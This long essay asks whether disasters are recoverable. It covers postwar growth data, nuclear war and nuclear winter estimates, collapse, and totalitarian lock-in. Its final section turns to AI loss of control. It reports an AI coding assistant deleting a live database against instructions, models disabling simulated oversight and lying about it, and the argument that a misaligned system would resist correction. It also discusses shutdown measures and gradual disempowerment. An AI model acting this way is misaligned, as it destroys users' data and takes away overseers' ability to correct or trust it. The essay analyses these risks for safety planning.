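The two-break study also found little change in the United States, where growth after 1955 was only 5% higher than before 1929 (1.85% a year against 1.77%). Canada also stayed fairly close to its original path. But the wars did far less damage to these two countries than to Japan and much of Europe. Ben-David and colleagues warn against generalising from the American record, because it was not typical even of rich countries. *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth* (Papell and Prodan, 2014) later compared three possibilities over more than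 139 years: no lasting change, a lasting change in the level of output only, and a lasting change in both level and growth rate. Its results were also evidence against constant growth.

The evidence for Germany is less clear. The two-break test could not reject a unit root in German output per head when the trend's slope could change, so the German growth rates in the table are uncertain. It did reject a unit root when the trend could jump but its slope could not change, with jumps in 1944 and 1946. That version has a constant underlying growth rate, which fits Eichengreen and Ritschl's finding that Germany returned to its pre-1914 path. The test with changing slopes also could not reject a unit root for Italy, the Netherlands or Switzerland.

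More generally, Papell and Prodan (2006) point out that rejecting a unit root in these tests doesn't show that the economy recovered to its old trend. The breaks are by definition permanent, so the economy may have returned to a new trend instead. They proposed a test in which two breaks must cancel each other out, so that the economy ends up back where it would have been without them. Another problem is that the random series used for comparison contain no breaks, so an unusual result may mean only that the real series has some.

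### Did the wars cause the faster growth?

A break in 1944 or 1945 doesn't show what caused the change. There is some evidence that war damage contributed to the fast growth immediately afterwards. Across the 16 countries, those that fell hardest at their first break, relative to their second, also tended to grow much faster between the breaks than after them. The correlation was strong, at −0.81 (negative because the falls are negative numbers). Jánossy's theory of reconstruction growth would predict this pattern.

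Rebuilding doesn't explain why growth settled at a higher rate once the recovery was over. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral in both wars, and they ended up growing faster too, without bombed cities to rebuild. The cause could have been new technology, freer trade or better economic policy, and the war may have encouraged some of these. I don't think the data can settle this.

Ben-David and colleagues can't show that the higher growth rates were permanent. They think their results fit best with theories in which growth can keep speeding up because knowledge builds on itself. But they admit that with limited data, nobody can distinguish a permanent rise in the growth rate from a very long adjustment. Their data also end in 1989, just before the Japanese economy began to stagnate. With a few more decades of data, Japan's growth rate of 3.3% a year would look less permanent.

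### What happens after other disasters

The recoveries after 1945 are famous partly because they went so well. Studies that pool many disasters give a less cheerful picture.

Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, used more than a century of consumer spending data from 24 countries to estimate how much of each fall in consumption was temporary and how much was permanent. On average, roughly half of the lost consumption came back. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the average fall at about 30%, with the low point after six years. If half of that is permanent, consumption ends up about 15% below where it would have been.

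The same four economists changed their estimate of the recovered share as they revised their work. In a draft, Ursua, Steinsson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the average fall was 19% and that only about a third of it was recovered. Barro, Nakamura and colleagues (2009) put the recovered share at more than half. "Roughly half" is their latest estimate, and the exact fraction seems to depend a good deal on the model.

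Some of the rebound in consumption after a war also happens simply because the state takes less output for the army.

Half the loss could be permanent even though France and Japan overtook their old paths, because a country can suffer a permanent loss and also start growing faster for some other reason. Suppose output ends up 15% lower for good, while growth rises from 1.3% to 2.4% a year. Output will reach its old path after about 15 years. Measured against the prewar trend, the country will then have recovered completely. But if growth would have sped up anyway, it will still be 15% poorer than it should be. The same data fit both conclusions, which differ only in what they assume would have happened without the war.

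Other kinds of disaster seem to do more lasting harm. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery*, studied a large set of rich and poor countries and found that the output lost in financial crises, and in some kinds of political crisis, was mostly not regained. After civil wars, however, output partly rebounded.

Two later papers checked these results. Mueller (2012), in a comment on the paper, showed that the way it recorded civil wars had misrepresented their effects. After the correction, the average civil war reduced output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis in the study. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, objected to the method. The usual approach estimates year-to-year changes in output and chains them together to trace the effects of a crisis, so a small mistake in the model can grow with each step. They instead estimated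 the effect at each later date directly, using data on 99 countries from 1974 to 2001. They still found that an average banking crisis reduced output by about 10%, with little sign of recovery.

Banking crises destroy no buildings and kill nobody directly, yet they have had more lasting effects than the bombing of Japan. One possible reason is that countries often enter a financial crisis with output above its sustainable path. Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence of excessive optimism about growth beforehand, and in that case some of the "lost" output would not have lasted anyway. Civil wars need a different explanation. They often leave a country with a weak government or none that everyone accepts, whereas after 1945 Germany and Japan had occupying powers that could keep order. These studies also cover many poorer countries, so the differences may reflect the country as much as the type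 of disaster.

### Which years to count

Whether a country regained its trend depends on how one draws the trend, and the Soviet Union is an example of how much that choice can vary. The last two columns of this table show what each of Harrison's three growth rates for Soviet output per worker would imply.

| Period | Yearly growth | Growth over the 15 years from 1946 to 1961 | Growth over a further 20 years |
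|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–61 | 3.8% | 75% | 111% |
| 1928–73 | 2.0% | 35% | 49% |
| 1913–73 | 1.3% | 21% | 29% |

Soviet output per worker rose by 75% between 1946 and 1961. An observer in 1961 who took this as the normal pace would have expected it to more than double by 1981. The American economist Abram Bergson, whom Harrison considers relatively sober, wrote that Khrushchev's plans to overtake the United States were often too optimistic but had "some basis in fact." He thought the Soviet state had an advantage because it could decide how much the country invested.

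But output was near its low point in 1946, so a trend measured from that year looks steep because it includes the recovery. Starting in 1928 is better, but output had not fully recovered from the First World War and the civil war by then. Harrison's longest period goes back to 1913, and at its growth rate of 1.3% the Soviet Union would never have caught up with Western Europe.

The longest period isn't necessarily the right one, though. To reach back to 1913, Harrison had to join a figure for output per head to a series for output per worker. More importantly, the 1.3% is an average over sixty years that included two world wars, a civil war, the seizure of the peasants' farms and Stalin's terror. These disasters presumably slowed growth, so historians who use the 1.3% as the standard for recovery are comparing against a figure that already includes the damage.

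### The output lost in between

Even a full return to the old path doesn't make up for the output lost in the meantime. Maddison's growth rates allow a crude estimate of that loss for the whole world. Output per head grew by 0.9% a year from 1913 to 1950, down from 1.3% before, which left it about 14% below the old path in 1950. At the postwar rate of 2.9%, it returned to that path around 1960.

If the gap widened steadily until 1950 and then closed steadily, it averaged about 7% over 47 years, which adds up to more than three years of world output. The true path was much less steady, and the Depression caused part of the shortfall. To make up the loss, world output had to rise above its old path and stay there for a time. It did, because growth remained high until 1973, but the extra income went to people alive in the 1960s, by which time many of those who had gone without in the 1920s and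 1940s had died.

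## Could the industrial age have ended in irrecoverable disaster?

The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity. The toll may have been no higher because industrial societies are hard to destroy, or because nobody yet had the means to destroy them. If the reason was a lack of means, it no longer held by 1960, when the United States had about 18,000 nuclear warheads, up from a handful of atomic bombs in 1945. Many of the new warheads were hydrogen bombs far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and the world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

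### Kahn's table

American planners' estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war rose from millions in the late 1940s to scores of millions by the mid-1950s, according to Burr (2023). Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, disagreed with the many people who concluded that such a war would be the end of everything. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) called thermonuclear war "a limited catastrophe" and argued that the limits might depend heavily on how a country had prepared.

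His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) gave figures for this in a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states". The last column here divides his figures by the American population at the time, about 180 million.

| Americans killed | Years until the economy recovers | Share of the population killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 1% |
| 5 million | 2 | 3% |
| 10 million | 5 | 6% |
| 20 million | 10 | 11% |
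| 40 million | 20 | 22% |
| 80 million | 50 | 44% |
| 160 million | 100 | 89% |

Kahn wanted readers to see that a war with 80 million dead is much worse than one with 40 million. A planner who thinks of both as doomsday has no reason to build the shelters that might prevent the additional 40 million deaths.

Kahn cited the Soviet Union as one precedent. He pointed out that the Germans had occupied an area with 40% of the Soviet population and industry, and that the country lost a third of its wealth but rebuilt in six years (Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*). The war killed about one Soviet citizen in eight, slightly more than the share in Kahn's fourth row, and output per head recovered after three years. His ten-year recovery estimate for that row therefore looks cautious.

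The disasters in the rows below it have no precedent. From the fourth row to the last, deaths rise eightfold and the recovery time rises tenfold, but no row gives the recovery time as "never", as if a larger disaster only made the same process take longer.

Kahn divided the United States into an "A country" of fifty to a hundred large cities and a "B country" of small towns and farmland. He thought the B country could survive without the cities and had the skills and resources to rebuild them in about ten years. This estimate rested on seven assumptions, which he himself called optimistic. He assumed that the political situation after the war would be favourable, that survivors would get through the first months and patch up what was left, that the economy would keep its momentum, and that planners would deal with particular bottlenecks. He also assumed that people would keep their "bourgeois"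 virtues, such as thrift and hard work, and that they would accept lower safety standards. (He suggested giving fairly contaminated food to people over forty or fifty, because most of them would die of other causes before it gave them cancer.) Finally, he assumed that nothing the study had left out would matter.

On these terms, Kahn could say that a war "would not preclude normal and happy lives" for most survivors, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*. But he also saw that, while people had asked how much a war with the older bombs would destroy, even the shortest war with hydrogen bombs raised "the question of the continuation of the nation", as Wohlstetter quotes him. Kahn described a Doomsday Machine, which would automatically destroy the world if an enemy attacked and which no government is known to have built, but he thought a good deterrent had to be controllable.

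Hirshleifer (1965), another RAND author, expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but held in *Economic Recovery* that the historical record did not justify pessimism about ultimate recovery. But that record includes only countries that kept most of their people and had some intact region to draw on.

### A race against the stockpile

The US Congress later commissioned its own study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), which compared attacks of different sizes. If the Soviet Union attacked only American nuclear forces, the economy would eventually recover, though replacing the dead would take decades. The Office thought that after a large attack on industry as well, a few million survivors could still run a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances, if they could organise themselves. But it also wrote that whether genuine recovery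 would be possible seemed "beyond calculation".

Things would get worse before they got better. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that after an attack on the Soviet Union, factories would run on their existing supplies and then close until deliveries resumed. Fuel would run out, and many workers would be sick or looking after the sick.

Suppose the survivors need 70 units of goods a year to stay alive and keep their equipment working, but produce only 60. If they have 20 units stored, they can cover the gap for two years. If production passes 70 in that time, they can start to rebuild. If it doesn't, people starve or machinery goes unrepaired, which makes production fall further and the gap widen.

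Solow's growth model has no such trap, because in it people save the same share of their income however poor they are. If the model includes a minimum that people must consume, an economy below a certain threshold shrinks instead of recovering. Germany in 1946 stayed above its threshold because it had coal under the ground, working machines and American food shipments.

### Nuclear winter

The largest effect that Kahn's study left out was smoke. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and several other scientists worked out that burning cities could darken the whole planet. A big enough fire lifts soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. Sunlight heats the dark particles, so they rise further and stay up for years. Less light reaches the ground, temperatures drop and harvests fail, even in countries that had no part in the war.

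Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, fed six amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people each country could still feed. The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between the United States and Russia.

| Weapons (explosive power of each) | Soot, millions of tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
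|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (15 kilotons) | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 (15 kilotons) | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 (50 kilotons) | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 (100 kilotons) | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 (100 kilotons) | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 (100 kilotons) | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, famine kills far more people than the bombs do. Muehlhauser guesses that the deaths of 15% of humanity might knock civilisation off course. That would now be about 1.2 billion people, and a regional war could kill more. But even in the worst case, Australia and New Zealand could feed their own populations, at least until refugees arrived.

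The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers go on planting the same crops in the cold. Continuing to trade and switching to crops that tolerate the cold would save many people. On the other hand, the model also assumes that there are no civil wars and that farmers still have fuel and fertiliser.

The more basic dispute is over how much soot would rise high enough to do serious harm. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot stayed too low to do much harm. Critics replied that the team had modelled the fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense Asian city. A 2020 study from Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the result depended largely on how much fuel the fires had. Evidence from real fires is mixed. Smoke from the burning Kuwaiti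 oil wells of 1991 stayed low, whereas smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere and remained there for months.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal has shaped their judgement. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence about how much fuel there is to burn in a city such as Karachi.

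The most thorough recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not choose between them. Congress requested the report, which did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. According to Ross, the committee found that studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the globe, but disagree about whether that much would get there. The National Academies judged the fires themselves and people's behaviour afterwards to be especially uncertain. The report also warned that cooling might persist for decades after the smoke had cleared, because oceans respond slowly. A United Nations panel should publish its own assessment in 2027.

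The same report criticises earlier studies for assuming wars larger than today's arsenals would allow, and suggests that countries would probably use about half their weapons. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's last row. So the figure of 5.3 billion is probably too high for a war now. It is harder to dismiss for the 1980s, when the superpowers had about five times as many weapons as exist today.

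The nuclear powers came close to using their nuclear weapons by accident at least once. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no proof, but thought a real attack would begin with more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have ordered a counterattack, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him.

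During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain believed war had begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing it.

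### Could the survivors rebuild?

In even the worst case in Xia's table, more than 2 billion of today's 8 billion people survive. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has looked at much worse cases. If a disaster killed 99.99% of humanity, about 800,000 people would remain, scattered over many places, and humans would die out only if every surviving group did.

Suppose the 800,000 live in 800 groups of a thousand, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance that all of them die out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. But soot that ruins one group's harvest would ruin its neighbours' harvests too, so the chance would be higher. Nobody knows how strongly the groups' fates would be linked.

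People who survived a collapse might also fail to rebuild. In a rough draft from 2019–20, Rodriguez asked whether people reduced to hunting and gathering would ever return to industry. She later released the draft with a warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She was confident that they would return to farming, because people invented it independently in several parts of the world once the climate had settled after the last ice age. She was less sure about the industrial revolution, which has happened only once.

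She guessed that the return would take between 100 and 33,000 years. Humans and their close ancestors have survived natural dangers for about 870,000 years, so she put the yearly risk of natural extinction at 1 in 870,000. That comes to about 0.01% over a century and just under 4% over 33,000 years. She therefore put the odds of recovery at between about 97% and 99.99%.

Those odds are too high because the calculation assumes that people will eventually rebuild industry unless a natural disaster wipes them out first. Whether they would rebuild at all is the main uncertainty. A small farming population could live for 100,000 years without ever building a steam engine. Rodriguez herself came to think stagnation was more likely than she had in the draft, mainly because of long-lasting climate change.

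The usual reason to expect stagnation is that industrial societies have already burned the coal that was easiest to reach. They have also mined much of the best phosphate rock, which they need for fertiliser. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that by 1850 England and Wales would have needed a forest larger than their own land area to replace the coal they burned. If a lack of accessible coal made energy very expensive, output might grow no faster than population, and people would stay poor.

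Expensive fuel seems more likely to delay a second industrial revolution than to prevent it. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and survivors would have enormous amounts of scrap metal, which takes far less energy to melt than ore takes to smelt. Rivers could drive generators. A small population would also have more wood per person. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, which is half a hectare each for 8 billion people but 50 hectares each for 80 million. Plenty of coal remains in the ground, although using more of it now leaves less for anyone who has to start again.

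Lost knowledge is harder to assess. Survivors would have libraries and broken machines to copy, and they would know that electricity and vaccines are possible, which the first inventors did not. But a lathe manual is little use to people who have no steel and have never seen a lathe working. Rodriguez thinks that recovery becomes much harder if it takes longer than a human lifetime, because by then everyone who ran the old systems has died. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that Tasmanians lost bone tools and other skills after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because too few people remained to learn from. Other anthropologists dispute his explanation, but if he is right, survivors would need many people practising these skills to keep them alive, even with libraries.

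Michael Geruso and Dean Spears point out in *Depopulation and Longtermism* that population growth isn't guaranteed either, and that technical progress depends partly on how many people there are to make it. If the population did grow at 1% a year, roughly the world's rate in the 1930s, 80 million people would take about 460 years to become 8 billion. If it didn't grow, groups that have more children would still make up more of the population over many generations, which might eventually restore growth.

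Haydn Belfield reviews these arguments in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). He concludes that collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to a permanent loss of civilisation, but that nobody can rule out either outcome. This seems about right, though confidence in it has to come from reasoning, because no society has ever rebuilt industry without another industrial society to learn from or trade with. Belfield thinks the more important question is which political and moral systems would dominate the world the survivors rebuilt.

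### Warming and extinct species

Some losses of the industrial age are already permanent. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, before hunters and loggers destroyed their flocks. The last known one died in Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914, about a month after the First World War began. By 1924 France had regained its prewar output, but no amount of work or investment can bring back the pigeons. The intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, estimated in 2019 that about a million species were at risk of extinction. After past mass extinctions, the variety of life took roughly 10 million years to recover.

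Warming also lasts much longer than an economic recovery. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues found in 2009 that temperatures would stay high for at least a thousand years after people stopped emitting carbon dioxide. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, expects seas to rise 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5°C.

Humanity could still recover from such a catastrophe, since people can become richer and go on governing themselves on a warmer planet with fewer species. An atoll country such as Tuvalu might not, because its land would be under water. Warming could do its worst damage in combination with another disaster. A rich society can breed new crops and build sea walls, but the survivors of a nuclear war would have to restart farming without the stable climate in which their ancestors first learned it.

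The industrial age came closer to a different kind of disaster, severe damage to the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In the twentieth century chemical companies filled refrigerators and spray cans with chlorine compounds that turned out to destroy ozone. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Bromine, a related element, destroys ozone about a hundred times as effectively, but nobody had chosen chlorine for that reason. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, said in his prize lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause.

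### A regime that did not fall

A lasting German victory need not have left the economy in ruins, since a dictatorship can rebuild quickly, as Stalin's did. But Germany planned to starve or expel tens of millions of people in Eastern Europe, and the peoples it targeted would never have recovered.

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines how long such a regime could have lasted. Caplan notes that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not fall to uprisings while at full strength. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died and their successors changed course. Caplan therefore regards succession as a totalitarian regime's great weakness. Another is the existence of freer countries, which show subjects that people live better elsewhere and give leaders a reason to reform before they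 fall behind.

On this view, a regime could last if it ruled the whole world and either found a way to pick equally ruthless successors or had a leader who hardly aged. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how important he thinks it is for some places to remain outside the regime's control.

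North Korea is a partial exception. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice without much reform, despite bordering a far richer South Korea. So a dictatorship can survive both succession and the example of a more successful neighbour, though one small country that needs Chinese trade is weak evidence about an empire.

By Caplan's tests, even a victorious Germany probably could not have lasted forever. Hitler turned 56 in 1945 and had no settled way to choose a successor. The United States was out of his reach and about to have the atomic bomb. But a Reich that controlled Europe might have lasted for generations, which would have been effectively permanent for anyone living under it.

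### Which conditions would have gone

Each route to something worse would have removed a different mix of the four conditions behind the recovery after 1945.

| Route | Most people survive | Skills survive | Intact places to draw on | Peace and a working government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, little soot | Perhaps not in the countries attacked | Partly | Yes, abroad | In doubt where the bombs fell |
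| Nuclear war, much soot | Perhaps not anywhere | In doubt after a generation | Very few | In doubt almost everywhere |
| Warming and species loss | Probably | Yes | Yes, but changed | Probably |
| Totalitarian victory in Europe | Not among the victims | Mostly | Yes, overseas | Yes, but nobody can remove it |
| Totalitarian rule of the world | Depends on the regime | Yes | None outside its control | Yes, but nobody can remove it |

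A war that produces a lot of soot is the only disaster considered here that threatens all four conditions for recovery at once, and it became possible only after the recoveries from the Second World War were well under way. Until then, the damage from industrial disasters was limited, because no army could reach everyone and no fire could spoil every harvest. From the 1950s on, whether recovery was possible depended on which disaster happened. A world dictatorship could meet every condition for economic recovery and still be irrecoverable.

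## What would make an AI failure irrecoverable?

In 2025 an AI coding assistant wiped a company's live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Whether that counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, covers risks from humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that the incident fits a literal reading of this definition, even though the assistant was easy to stop.

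The International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, has a stricter definition. Its 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

The new wording separates failures in which people can regain control from those in which they can't, which the old wording treated as one. The first kind may be a recoverable catastrophe, even if people regain control only after enormous losses, as the Second World War was for the Soviet Union. In the second, people permanently lose their power to choose, whatever happens to output. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a whole emergency plan on this distinction. He notes that cases where control can't be regained need not involve extinction and could range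 from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, provided that the result is locked in indefinitely.

Usage is still unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase and applies it both when people passively hand over control and when AI systems undermine it. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can also lose control if AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI system gains control. Nobody would then be in charge, much as no single government controlled Russia in 1919.

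### Pricing the damage

Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to clarify these definitions by looking at the scenarios people fear. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were specific enough to estimate their economic cost. They graded the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

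| Degree | Harm | Stopping it | Scenarios out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Under about $1.4 billion | Fairly easy | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great, but short of an existential catastrophe | Difficult, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, such as human extinction | Impossible | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from the American government's threshold for a cyberattack of national importance. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people manage to take the machines offline.

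Persistence, in this scheme, is different from irrecoverability. Stix and colleagues compare it to the difficulty of stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, and leave aside the work of standing them up again. They also had to use the same cost estimate for both persistence and severity, so the second measure adds no information to the first. Their score for a disaster is

100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion).

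The table below applies this formula to several losses, taking world output as roughly $110 trillion a year.

| Loss | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a national-level event | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| Cheapest of the 12 scenarios | $30 billion | 71 |
| One year of world output | $110 trillion | 95 |
| Three years of world output | $330 trillion | 98 |
| Top of the scale | $550 trillion | 100 |

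Between 1913 and 1960, the world lost about three years of output compared with its earlier path. The world economy made up that loss, yet a loss of that size scores 98 on a scale where extinction scores 100. The scale was meant to be rough, and its creators invite others to improve it, but no estimate of cost could show whether people could recover.

The study also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for the study's method. This is a serious omission for assessing recovery, since people could lose all influence over their future while economic output kept growing.

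### Extinction

The simplest way for an AI failure to be irrecoverable is for it to leave no survivors, which would make the other conditions for recovery irrelevant. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research institute RAND examined how an AI system might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but they judged it immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet.

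On their analysis, an AI system would have to aim at human extinction, control important physical systems, and get help from people who did not realise what they were helping with. It would also have to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. Such a project would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond.

That agrees with what is known about nuclear winter, which leaves billions of people alive even in the worst case researchers have modelled. Unlike soot, however, a hostile AI system might pursue the groups of survivors it had missed.

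But a system whose only goal was to stop people from interfering with it would not need to find every last person. It could leave most of humanity alive, as long as they could not switch it off.

### A system that resists correction

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems could take control in this way only if they had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave them the opportunity.

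An AI system could come to resist correction without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. AI researchers call a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. A misaligned system that could plan ahead would have a reason to resist correction, because a corrected version would no longer pursue its current goal.

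The same report describes laboratory tests in which AI models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In early 2026, before the incidents of the following summer, the report judged that current systems fell well short of what a loss of control would require, partly because they could not work on their own for long enough.

If such a system entrenched itself, most people might survive with their skills intact, but recovery would fail because the conflict would not end. Germany began to rebuild after a surrender that removed the regime responsible for the war and left occupying powers able to keep order. An entrenched AI system would never surrender, and people would have to rebuild using power stations and networks that it might control. If it operated in every country, no intact region could send help.

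The strongest reason to doubt this picture is that AI systems need extensive physical support. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies, and thinks an advanced system would need all five to function on a global scale. Like most of the wealth in Mill's argument about recovery, computer chips wear out and need replacing, and only a few highly specialised factories can make the most advanced ones. If a tenth of a system's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would still work after ten years (0.9^10). A system that had disabled its human workforce would therefore struggle to keep running unless robots could already do the work.

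But people depend on the same infrastructure. Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes. The mildest affect no more than a single data centre, the next restrict networks and computing more widely, and the most drastic shut down power and production. These could stop an AI system that nothing else would stop, but they would also disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He proposes using each class only when the failure threatens about as much damage as the measure would do.

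In 1946 a shortage of coal kept undamaged German factories idle. A drastic shutdown to stop an AI system would deliberately create a similar bottleneck, and people might have to maintain it until they were sure the system could not return. A government that expected the shutdown to cause mass starvation might also wait too long to order it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare food supplies and backup power, partly so that leaders would be willing to act.

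He also suggests measures to keep it possible to regain control. Power plants could have physical switches that no software can bypass, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. He admits that nobody has yet listed everything that would be needed or found an organisation to manage the work. The proposals also assume that the best existing security would hold against a system far more capable than any person. Still, they show that whether a failure is irrecoverable depends partly on how people build power grids and robots beforehand.

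### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without a conflict. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, so even a harsh ruler had to keep most of the population alive and working.

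As AI replaces people in each of these roles, that pressure weakens. Workers have no leverage in a strike if nobody needs their labor. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated firms has less to fear from its citizens. People would normally use politics to correct a bad economy, or their economic power to correct a bad government, but they could lose both at once. By the time they agreed that something had gone wrong, they might no longer be able to correct it.

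During the Soviet recovery, Stalin's government did not need its people's consent, but it still needed them to mine coal and bring in the harvest. After full automation, however, output could return to its old level, or far exceed it, with hardly any human involvement.

Next, people would lose skills. Gruetzemacher calls it "slow capture" when people come to depend on AI over many years and forget how to do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some early, small-scale evidence of this from a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. They could presumably regain the skill with practice, but it would be harder to acquire for a generation that had never learned it and had no experienced colleagues left to teach them.

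A country that saw the danger could choose to keep people in charge, but it might fall behind economically as a result. Suppose its economy grows by 3% a year while a fully automated rival's grows by 6%. If both economies start at the same size, the rival's will be twice as large after about 24 years. The cautious country would then be poorly placed to help anyone else recover, and might struggle to defend itself.

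One objection is that people can have power without doing useful work. Pensioners produce little, but in many democracies they are among the most influential voters. Law and ownership could protect everyone else in a similar way. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour, so their position is weak evidence about a state that depends on nobody's.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which was careful about safety, became the leader, while lax practices contributed to the failure of Uber's and Cruise's efforts.

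But they also give a counterexample. Critics have blamed social media's recommendation algorithms for many social harms, and neither the market nor regulators have done much in response. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is partly because a car crash has an obvious cause, while researchers still disagree about what social media has done. Gradual disempowerment would resemble social media much more than a car crash. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledged that they should have said more about how societies can withstand such diffuse harms.

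Nobody knows how far the process could go before it became irreversible. People who still had the vote, the necessary skills and some control over the power supply could reverse even heavy dependence on AI. They would have to act before losing all three, and there might be no single event to warn them.

### Regimes and values that last

Gradual disempowerment could leave nobody in charge, but AI could also let a small group stay in charge for a very long time. Dictatorships have usually depended on soldiers who might disobey and successors who might change course. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove both weaknesses. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can.

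In their account, the founders of a regime would first build AI systems that understood and shared its goals. Because such systems are digital, the regime could store exact copies of them in many places and check later systems against the originals. AI would then do the work of the police, the army and the civil service. If the regime also had no rivals strong enough to overthrow it, it could survive for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

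A simple example shows why copying matters so much. Suppose a stored instruction has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given period. With three independent copies and a rule that the majority wins, the instruction is lost only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,300. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. If the regime repairs the damaged copies after each period, errors do not build up. A human dynasty has nothing comparable, since an heir is never an exact copy of the founder.

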